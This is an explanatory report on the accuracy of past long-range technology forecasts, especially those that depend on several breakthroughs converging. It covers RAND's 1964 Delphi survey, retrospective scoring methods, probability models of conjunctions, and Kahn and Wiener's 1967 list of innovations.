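# How well past long-range forecasts handled the convergence of several technologies

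## What these forecasts are and how they are scored

A long-range forecast is about events ten or more years ahead. Some long-range technology forecasts depend on a single advance, while a multi-breakthrough forecast comes true only if two or more separate advances arrive and someone can combine them. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected both kinds for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, by asking panels of experts when possible developments would happen. Among the 31 scientific breakthroughs, economically useful desalination of sea water had the earliest median date. A direct link between a person's brain and a computer that would extend the person's intelligence ranked twenty-third. Desalination plants already existed in 1964, so that forecast mostly needed a cheaper process. The brain link needed electrodes that living tissue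 would tolerate, a way to read nerve signals, some understanding of what the signals meant, and a computer fast enough to use them.

Forecasts like the brain link can fail at more points, but they need not be less accurate, because a forecaster who sees four obstacles can name a later date. The RAND panel did put the brain link well after desalination. Whether forecasters allow enough for the extra obstacles matters for nanotechnology and AI, where people use the record of old forecasts to judge how credible new ones are.

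### Three meanings of convergence

Technological convergence is the combination of previously separate technologies into one product, industry or field. People use the term for situations in which quite different things could go wrong.

The brain link forecast depended on several breakthroughs. Most of the link's parts did not exist in 1964, and the main doubt was whether they would exist by the forecast date.

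*Predicting the Emergence of Innovations from Technological Convergence* (Irmak, Thomas and Schnaars, 2008) examines five twentieth-century cases in which experts expected two or more existing technologies to combine into a new product and a new market. The technologies in such cases already work, but it is uncertain whether anyone can combine them at an acceptable price and whether people will want the result.

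Then there are convergences that nobody forecast. The economist Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, gives the laser and optical fibre as an example. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once; the first fibre-optic one, from 1988, could carry 40,000. Yet the patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's own laboratory, at first refused to patent the laser, because light had never been of any importance to communications. To see the point of it, the lawyers would have needed some sense of what optical fibre could become. Fibre did exist in the early 1960s, but only in a primitive form that could not carry telephone traffic. (A forecast of optical telephony in 1965 would therefore have sat awkwardly between a merger of existing technologies and a bet on a new one. The categories do blur.)

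A collection of forecasts omits convergences that nobody forecast, such as that of the laser and optical fibre. Even if most forecasts of convergence turned out wrong, that would not show that convergence is rare or slow. Gordon and Helmer openly acknowledged this limit, writing that their method could not hope to find unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on developments that one could extrapolate from the present.

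### How a retrospective works

A retrospective is a study that checks old forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a good model of the procedure because it spells out the rules. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the study and chose the documents.

Analysts work in three steps, beginning by extracting the claims. To qualify, a forecast needs a clear time frame of at least ten years, a due date far enough in the past, an identifiable method, and wording specific enough to check. Old forecasts use many vague words, so Mullins gave these words fixed meanings: "few" means three, "soon" means within one to five years, and "likely" means that the forecaster expected the event to happen. Analysts exclude forecasts that depend on "may" or "could".

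Next, researchers find out whether the event happened and in what year, using two independent sources where they can. A senior analyst reviews the finding. The last step is to judge the forecast against the outcome on three measures.

The hit rate is the share of a set of forecasts that came true on time. Mullins counted a forecast as on time if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year period and so a margin of three years, and it counts as right if the event happens from 1997 to 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event has to fall within that range.

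Temporal forecast error is the number of years between the date forecast and the date the event happened. Its signed version keeps the direction:

signed error = year the event happened − year forecast

The signed error is positive when the event came later than forecast, meaning the forecaster was too optimistic about speed, and negative when it came earlier. The absolute error gives only the size of the miss.

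Suppose five forecasts all date from 1990 and all name 2000.

| Event happened in | Signed error | Absolute error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | −4 | 4 | Wrong |
| 1998 | −2 | 2 | Right |
| 2003 | +3 | 3 | Right |
| 2007 | +7 | 7 | Wrong |
| Never | None | None | Wrong |

The hit rate is two in five, or 40%. The average signed error is only one year because early and late misses offset each other. The average absolute error is four years.

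The event in the last row has not happened, so it has no date from which to calculate an error, and both averages leave it out. Mullins could compute temporal errors only for events that had occurred. This could seriously distort the results for multi-breakthrough forecasts. If many of them remain unfulfilled because a necessary part is still missing, the average error will cover only the ones that came true and make the whole group's timing look more accurate than it was. The hit rate does not have this problem, since it counts an event that has not happened as a failure.

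Under the 30% rule, the window for a correct forecast widens with the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 gets nine years either way, so it counts as correct if the event happens between 1991 and 2009. If multi-breakthrough forecasts tend to name more distant dates, they also get wider windows. Mullins calls the 30% figure subjective, and reran the tests with windows from zero (only the exact year counts) to 100% of the forecast period.

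The rule can also mark a forecast wrong because the event happened early. Mullins read "by 1984" as "in 1984", so a 1964 forecast that something would appear by 1984 counts as right only if it appears between 1978 and 1990. If it appears in 1970, the forecast is true as worded but is scored as wrong. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes the method more generally for treating every forecast as a claim that some event will first occur in about a given year, which in many cases leads to counterintuitive verdicts.

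### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) is the source of that footnote. Muehlhauser wanted to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, so he looked for systematic studies of past ones. He found a few, commissioned the one by Mullins, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them. Each of his reasons applies to the comparison between single-advance and multi-breakthrough forecasts.

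The first difficulty in scoring is vague wording. Some old forecasts are easy to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The figure that year was close to 370 and passed 380 about six years later, so the forecast was false as worded, though the 30% rule would count it as right. A 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to score. Muehlhauser points out that the internet and its forerunners grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Multi-breakthrough forecasts probably suffer more from this problem, because they often describe things that had no settled name or measure at the time. Even precise forecasts can be uncheckable if nobody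 kept the relevant statistics, and Mullins could settle only 435 of 761 forecasts.

Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a poor one if they gave each 90%. Without those probabilities, a scorer can't tell which it is. This is especially frustrating with ambitious forecasts, because a writer may have offered the brain link as a long shot worth thinking about, but the scorer has to treat it as a flat prediction.

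Hit rates also lack a baseline. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by sticking to easy questions, so the rate means little unless we know what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have scored on the same questions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran a long study of expert political forecasts, addressed this by giving every question a fixed set of answers. Random guessing gets a question with three answers right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts with that rate.

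Old technology forecasts rarely allow a clean chance baseline, but Mullins built a random guesser by assuming that each event was equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. A forecast 18 or 19 years ahead, the average of the lengths from one to 36 years, has a window about 12 years wide, and 12 out of 59 is roughly the 21% that Mullins used as the guesser's hit rate. With no slack the guesser scores 1.6%, and with 100% slack it scores 60%. Muehlhauser finds this baseline unconvincing. One weakness is that it assumes the event happens at some point in the 59 years, which inflates the guesser's score, most of all for forecasts that need several uncertain things to go right.

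Weak incentives for accuracy are another problem. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range exercises had apparently never followed up on them. Forecasters who expect no one to check their work have less reason to be careful and perhaps more reason to make interesting predictions. If so, a poor record for the bolder forecasts might reflect forecasters' motives more than the difficulty of predicting the future.

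The last of his reasons that matters much here is weak causal inference. If multi-breakthrough forecasts have a lower hit rate, it could be because they also have longer horizons, vaguer wording, more enthusiastic authors or a different subject. Nobody assigned forecasters at random to predict one breakthrough or several, so we cannot infer from a raw difference in hit rates that the number of breakthroughs caused it.

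Muehlhauser knew of no large study of varied long-range forecasts that escaped these problems. Tetlock's came closest, but in 2019 the only published results were for forecasts a few years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues have since published evidence on the longer-range ones, according to a note from March 2023. Those forecasts concern elections, growth rates, defence budgets and the spread of weapons, so they provide some evidence about long-range forecasting but very little about forecasting technologies that have to converge.

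### Counting the breakthroughs

Comparing forecasts of one advance with forecasts of several also requires deciding how many advances each forecast depended on, and the existing collections are almost no help with this. Mullins recorded six attributes of every forecast, including its method, time frame and subject, but not the number of advances.

One of the rules even makes the comparison harder. When a forecast made two claims at once, Mullins split it and scored the halves separately. Suppose someone forecast that a cheap battery and a self-driving car would both exist by 2000. If only the battery arrived, the joint forecast failed, but the database would show one success and one failure, with no record that both had to happen. Mullins also excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", which were judged impossible to verify. There were few of them, but they are the ones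 in which forecasters state outright that one development depends on another.

The US Department of Defense tried a similar retrospective count in the 1960s, working backwards from finished weapons. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), describes how teams traced the new technology in 20 weapon systems to "research events", each a novel idea together with the work that first tested it. They found 710 events, or about 35 per system. According to the preface, a more exhaustive analysis might have identified more, since each team had only about three months per system and looked no further back than the Second World War.

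The number depends on the starting point. TRACES, a rival study from the same period, had no such cut-off. According to the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), it traced the history of magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computers, back to chemistry from 1895. The number depends just as much on the size of the unit counted. The same magazine reports that critics of Project Hindsight objected to its giving every event equal weight, so that the transistor counted as one event among hundreds.

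If a researcher counts advances in small enough units, almost every forecast is a multi-breakthrough forecast. In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared weapons with their predecessors of 10 to 20 years earlier and found that the improvement came largely from many innovations working together, only a tenth of which existed when engineers designed the older system. Those weapons were upgrades to existing kinds of equipment, and desalination would surely divide into dozens of events in the same way. The distinction between one advance and several is still usable, but only if the researcher fixes the unit beforehand and applies it to every forecast.

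Hindsight makes that hard. After a forecast fails, everyone knows which advances were missing, but after one succeeds, the advances behind it tend to look like ordinary progress. A researcher who counts breakthroughs after learning the outcome will therefore tend to count more of them for the failed forecasts. The study will then show that forecasts needing several breakthroughs do badly, even if the true number made no difference. Rosenberg warns against a similar mistake, being amused that earlier generations missed what seems obvious today.

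The best protection against hindsight is to count the breakthroughs a forecast needed from what people wrote at the time, before looking up what happened. Even then, the experts may disagree. Most of Gordon and Helmer's panel expected that doctors would be able to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes by 2000. A minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because the treatment would have to take place in the embryo, where doctors could not reach it. They thought doctors would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside the womb, which made two breakthroughs instead of the one the majority saw. Gene therapy now treats patients after birth, so a researcher counting today would probably not think to include the artificial womb.

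## What probability theory implies when several advances are needed

If correcting hereditary defects had required an artificial womb, the minority on Gordon and Helmer's panel would have been right to expect the correction later. An extra requirement gives a forecast one more way to fail, so it can only lower the chance of success or leave it unchanged. How much it lowers the chance depends on how the requirements are related, which people judge poorly by intuition.

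### The product rule

The joint probability of several events is the probability that all of them happen. For three advances A, B and C it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here "P(B given A)" means the probability of B if A has happened. The equation always holds, but it becomes simpler if the advances are independent, meaning that the arrival of one doesn't change the probability of the others. Then P(B given A) equals P(B), and we can multiply the three separate probabilities.

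Suppose three independent advances each have a 70% chance of arriving by 2000. The chance that all three arrive by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%. With five such advances, it is 17%. A forecaster can therefore be right that each advance will probably arrive in time but wrong to conclude that all of them probably will. Each of the three advances would need about a 79% chance for all three to have an even chance of arriving by 2000.

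### Waiting for the last advance

To see what this does to dates, suppose that an advance which hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in every year. Its waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. If the median wait is 20 years, the advance has a 50% chance of arriving by year 20, 75% by year 40, and in general

P(arrived by year t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20)

If three advances are independent and each has a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/20) of arriving by year t, the probability that all three have arrived by then is the cube of that expression. At year 20, each advance has a one in two chance of having arrived, but the chance that all three have is one in eight. That chance reaches one half after about 46 years, when 1 − 2^(−t/20) equals 0.794, the cube root of 0.5.

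If any one of the three advances would be enough, the forecast fails only while all three are missing. The chance that all three are still missing after t years is 2^(−3t/20), which falls to one half after about 7 years (20/3).

| Number of advances | Median wait for all of them | Median wait for any one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 35 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 46 years | 7 years |
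| 5 | 59 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 78 years | 2 years |

The first few extra requirements add the most delay. Requiring three advances instead of one adds 26 years, while requiring ten instead of five adds only 19.

These delays are large because the exponential model makes each date very uncertain. Suppose instead that each advance's date follows a bell curve centred on year 20 with a standard deviation of five years. The median wait for all three is then only about 24 years. If people knew exactly when each advance would arrive, and all were due in year 20, there would be no delay at all. So the penalty for needing several advances comes from uncertainty about their dates, which long-range forecasts have in abundance. (The exponential model probably overstates it for an advance that needs decades of groundwork, since the model allows arrival next year.)

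### Shared drivers and alternative routes

Advances are often related, for example because cheaper computing speeds up several of them at once. Suppose there is a 75% chance that computing keeps getting cheaper, and that each of three needed advances has a 90% chance of arriving on time if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each advance then has a 70% chance overall. The chance of getting all three on time is about 55%, compared with 34% if the advances were independent, because cheaper computing helps all of them.

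The shared driver also raises the chance that none of the three advances arrives, from under 3% if they were independent to 18%.

If we know only that three advances each have a 70% chance, the probability that all three arrive could be anything from 10% to 70%. It is 70% if they always arrive or fail together. It is 10% if no two ever fail together, which is roughly what would happen if they competed for the same money and at most one lost out. A forecaster who multiplies the three chances to get 34% is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the advances are independent.

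Alternative routes are different ways to reach the same result, and only one has to work. They can completely offset the effect of extra requirements. If a requirement has two independent routes, each with a 70% chance of success, it fails only when both fail, so its chance of success is 91%. A forecast with three such requirements, independent of one another, has a 75% chance of coming true, compared with 70% for a forecast of a single advance with one route.

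In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern Branwen argues that most technological goals can be reached by many routes, and that critics go wrong by showing only that one is blocked. His main examples are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each method they considered faced formidable obstacles and had critics who predicted failure. But a bomb could use either enriched uranium or plutonium, and there were several ways to produce the material, so the Manhattan Project worked on more than one at once. Apollo is a weaker example of parallel work, because NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon and chose one in 1962, years before the landing.

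Both projects also had enormous budgets and are famous because they succeeded. An alternative route raises the odds of success only if someone funds it, and routes that depend on the same driver help less because they tend to fail together. Alternative routes still matter when assessing old forecasts, because a step that looks essential, like the artificial womb, may turn out to be avoidable.

### How people judge combined events

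In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between gambles to test whether they can judge such combinations. According to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), all the gambles involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
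|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven draws, choosing the less likely event both times. The probabilities in each pair differ by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

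Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. People start from the 90% chance of drawing one red marble and don't come down far enough for seven in a row. In the other bet, they start from 10% and don't go up far enough. If forecasters do the same, they will overestimate the chance that every required advance will arrive and underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes will work.

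Later experiments found the first of these errors even when people gave their own numbers. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half the respondents consistently kept this probability at or below their figure for the least likely event, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated it. Practice doesn't seem to eliminate the error. When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the separate events, their estimates followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

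Technology forecasts usually come as stories. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied how people judge probability when a combined event makes a better story than its parts. In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and chose whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Judging a combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

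*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) questions whether the Linda answer is a mistake. It points out that the students know little about Linda while the experimenters might know more, so the wording of the options could be a clue.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with forecasters is closer to this report's subject and avoids part of this problem, because each person saw only one version of the question. The 115 participants were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and most were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high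 despite the added requirement. A question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption produced a smaller gap, with 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. People may have rated the detailed version too high because it made a good story, or the plain version too low because few of them thought of an invasion as a way for relations to break down. Tversky and Kahneman's account of a similar result allows for the second explanation. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake. The second wording reminded them of a cause. For technology forecasts, a detailed scenario can make people too confident in one path, while a forecast without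 details can seem too unlikely because nobody has thought of some of the ways it could come true.

Breaking the question up helps people judge combinations. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65% of students wrongly gave the combination a higher figure. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

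### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the Istanbul experiment in a post called *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who add details to their predictions. He later came to think that correcting for this error could lead to a worse one, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they split an outcome into many steps and multiply estimates that ignore how the steps relate, which gives too low a probability.

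His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, the chance of passing the last two was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account of the argument, prediction markets put that chance at 75%.

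Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people use unconditional estimates where the product rule calls for conditional ones. The estimate for stage five should assume that Trump has already won four times, in which case he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver had in mind. A small model, in which Trump's strength is a shared driver of all six stages, shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, which is Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, and after four wins his chance of passing the last two is 72%.

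Even people who know the rule find it hard to apply. Yudkowsky notes that we change our minds much less when we imagine a surprising success than when we see one.

Multiplying the probabilities of the listed steps also gives too low an answer when the outcome can happen without one of them. Silver's last stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one.

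Finally, people are reluctant to give high probabilities. Suppose an outcome requires ten steps, and each has a 98% probability given the ones before it. The outcome then has an 82% chance, but a cautious forecaster who caps each step at 90% will get 35%. Someone who wants a low answer can also always list more steps. This matters for AI forecasts too, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of transformative AI by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps.

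Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had started to go wrong. Yudkowsky also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous" example. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional. He had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest, and he wanted to see how well the method had worked in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, someone quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. This is an anecdote, but Yudkowsky offers no broader track record either.

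The two warnings apply to different ways of judging how likely an outcome is. People risk the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed scenario as a whole, without asking how likely each part is. Most old technology forecasts probably fall into this group, since they rarely included probabilities. The multiple-stage fallacy is a risk when someone, often a critic, lists many steps and multiplies their probabilities. For such a list, it helps to ask whether the outcome could still happen if a given step failed, and whether success at the early steps would make the later ones more likely.

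Sometimes the answer to both questions is no, and the low number should be taken seriously. Branwen accepts this where a law of physics rules the goal out, or where every version of some step is very hard. For example, he compares two ways of producing a highly optimized human genome. Breeding embryos in the laboratory over many generations requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and probably only one procedure would work. Building the genome from scratch requires joining its chemical units, which chemists can do in several ways. Branwen therefore expects building from scratch to arrive first, even though embryo breeding had a considerable head start.

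### When the components depend on each other

The product rule no longer applies once every component exists. But a convergence can still stall after that, because changing one part of a combined product disrupts the others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) models how much this slows progress.

In their model a technology has n components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a component at random. Changing it affects d components, counting itself, and all d get new random costs. The inventor keeps the change only if those d costs add up to less than before. After many attempts, the total cost follows a power law:

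cost ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γ × d*)

Here t is the number of attempts, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The design complexity d* equals d if every component affects the same number of others.

The reason is that probabilities multiply, as the case γ = 1 shows. With a single independent component, the chance that a random new cost is lower than the current one is proportional to the current cost, so halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. With three linked components, several random costs have to be low at once, so halving the cost cuts the chance to an eighth. In the long run, a tenfold fall in cost takes ten times as many attempts if d is one, and a thousand times as many if d is three.

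The number of components n does not appear in α, so adding components lengthens the slow start but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. A product with fifty loosely connected parts can therefore eventually improve faster than one with five tightly connected parts, which is another reason not to judge a forecast by the number of components involved.

If some components have more links than others, bottlenecks appear. Each component has a smallest group of parts that an inventor can change together to improve it. The design complexity d* is the size of the largest of these groups, so the component that is hardest to improve determines the overall rate of improvement. If there is only one such component, it comes to dominate the cost, which then stays level for long periods and occasionally drops sharply.

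McNerney and colleagues proposed a test against real technologies but did not run it. Basnet and Magee (2017) ran it in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, using 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. An extended version of the model predicts that the yearly rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d. Engineers' maps of which parts affect which were too scarce to use, so Basnet and Magee used patents instead. They read 60 patents to find words that signal conflicts between components and chose six, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". They then counted these words in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology.

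Technologies whose patents used the words less often improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so word count explains about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. In random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

This support is moderate and comes from a crude measure. The words were most common in patents for aircraft, power transmission and flywheels, and least common in those for CT scanners, superconductors and MRI. Machines that handle a lot of power have more side effects, which is one reason their parts interfere with each other, but these machines may also improve slowly for other reasons. In the model, improvement comes from blind trial and error, while real engineers learn from earlier attempts and redesign products to remove the links between parts. The model also describes how an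 existing technology gets cheaper, so it is more relevant to mergers of working technologies than to forecasts like the brain link, where the parts were missing.

### What the record should show

If forecasters treat several required advances much as they would treat one, their multi-breakthrough forecasts should have lower hit rates. How much lower depends on the scoring. The exponential model gives these figures for advances with a median wait of 20 years:

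| Forecast | Years ahead | Chance it has happened by then | Hit rate under Mullins's 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advance | 20 | 50% | 21% |
| Three advances, treated like one | 20 | 13% | 15% |
| Three advances, with the right allowance | 46 | 50% | 36% |

Under the 30% rule, the gap between forecasts that need one advance and forecasts that need three is only about six percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a gap that small, a researcher would need roughly 700 forecasts of each kind, far more than Mullins could settle. Forecasters who allowed correctly for the extra advances would score better on three advances than on one, partly because a more distant date has a wider window. A low hit rate for forecasts that need several advances would therefore be evidence that forecasters fail to allow for the extra ones, as the experiments suggest they do.

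The same failure should make these events arrive later than forecast. In the model, a forecaster who names year 20 for all three advances is typically 26 years too early. The delay should be easier to see than the difference in hit rates, if researchers also count the events that have not yet happened.

Forecasts should be an exception when the advances they require share a cause. If one cause completely controlled all three advances, they would arrive together, with a median wait of 20 years instead of 46, and the forecast would do as well as one about a single advance. Forecasts that depend on the same cause should also succeed or fail together, so twelve correct forecasts that all relied on cheaper computing are closer to one independent success than to twelve.

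## Scored collections of forecasts from governments, industry and think tanks

A whole group of forecasts in one famous list does seem to have come true because computing became cheaper. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the long-term future, and Anthony Wiener published the list in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. It names one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Researchers have since scored this list and several other collections. None of these researchers set out to compare forecasts of one advance with forecasts of several, but their results contain some evidence on how the two compare.

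### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list after the century had ended. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how the scoring worked. Eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities rated each innovation independently on a five-point scale:

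| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A truly remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not yet true, but it might happen |
| 4 | Wrong |
| 5 | So wrong that the judge wondered what the forecasters were thinking |

Albright counted an innovation as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of them passed.

This test favours surprising successes over dull ones. If six judges give an innovation a 2 and the other two give it a 3, the average is 2.25 and it fails, although three quarters of the judges think it happened. If two of those six had found it remarkable enough for a 1, the average would be 2 and it would pass. The test therefore slightly favours forecasts that need several breakthroughs, if judges find them more remarkable when they come true.

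Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were accurate, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight, which included health, materials, defence, aerospace and transport.

This counts against the idea that forecasts fail because they depend on several advances. A computer network needs processors, memory, software and a way to send data, all good enough at the same time, so by that reasoning computers and communication should have been among the worst fields. Albright's explanation is that the underlying technologies had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and that this was already apparent in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, and what they learned lowered costs further. If so, the four advances had a shared cause, and a forecaster only had to be right that one trend would continue.

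But the computing forecasts may also have been easier, because some of them mostly required an existing product to spread. Muehlhauser lists the four best-rated and four worst-rated innovations, which give some idea of how much this matters. The last column is a rough judgment of what each innovation still needed in 1967.

| Rated | Innovation | Still needed in 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide and locally, perhaps using satellites, lasers and light pipes | Several advances, with more than one route |
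| Best | Pervasive business use of computers | Cheaper versions of existing machines |
| Best | Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Stronger satellites and cheaper receivers |
| Best | Many applications for lasers and masers (their microwave counterparts) | Various separate uses, only some of which had to work |
| Worst | Human hibernation for hours or days | One medical advance |
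| Worst | Human hibernation for months or years | The same advance, taken further |
| Worst | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power | Safe use and public acceptance |
| Worst | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Detection, tracking and interception, all at low cost |

The number of advances a forecast required doesn't separate the best forecasts from the worst. Cheap worldwide communication probably needed more new technology than human hibernation did, yet it ranked highest. Nuclear excavation failed even though the explosives already existed and the United States had used them to dig test craters. Only missile defence seems to have failed because too many things had to work together, and it also had to work against an opponent who could respond.

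Wording explains more of the pattern. The communication forecast puts "perhaps" before satellites, lasers and light pipes, so it could come true by any of several routes. The laser forecast is even safer, since it lists sensing, measuring, cutting, welding and several other uses, and would still be correct if some of them failed. The communication forecast also puts lasers next to light pipes only a few years after Bell Labs' patent lawyers had seen no connection between lasers and telephones. Someone did forecast that convergence, then, but only shortly before it began to look practical.

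The two hibernation forecasts depend on the same advance. If doctors can't put a person into hibernation for a day, they can't do it for a year either, so one missing advance accounts for two of the four worst forecasts. Successes can overlap in the same way, so the one hundred items contain fewer than one hundred independent tests.

Muehlhauser notes that the 45% hit rate has no baseline, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same innovations were. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

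Kahn and Wiener's level of confidence is also unclear. In their book, they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Yet they wrote that responsible people could be found who thought each innovation very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have put each of the original hundred above 83%, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

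If Muehlhauser's reading is correct, nearly all of the overconfidence was outside computing. The 80% hit rate in computing is close to what Kahn and Wiener expected, but the rate of 50% or less in other fields is far below that. They seem to have been about equally confident in every field, although only computing had a dependable trend behind it.

### RAND's survey of 1964

Kahn and Wiener gave almost all their innovations the same deadline, so their list can't show whether they allowed extra time for the harder ones. Gordon and Helmer asked for dates in their survey for RAND, so it is possible to check whether their respondents did.

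The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. RAND had developed the method to avoid the problems of committees. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) explains that a forceful member can sway an open discussion and that people feel pressure to conform. Delphi participants remain anonymous and do not have to argue face to face.

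Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people returned each one.

The science panel first listed 49 breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, the experts gave the probability that each breakthrough would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the breakthrough an even chance of arriving. They reported the median of those years and the range covering the middle half of the experts. In later rounds, the experts could revise their answers after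 reading the majority view and the reasons for disagreeing with it.

Some dates moved a long way. The median for widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had also changed the wording between rounds, so it's hard to say how much of this shift came from respondents changing their minds. On repeated questions, the middle range of answers typically shrank to five eighths of its original width, which shows that respondents agreed more but not that their forecasts became more accurate. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, and thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

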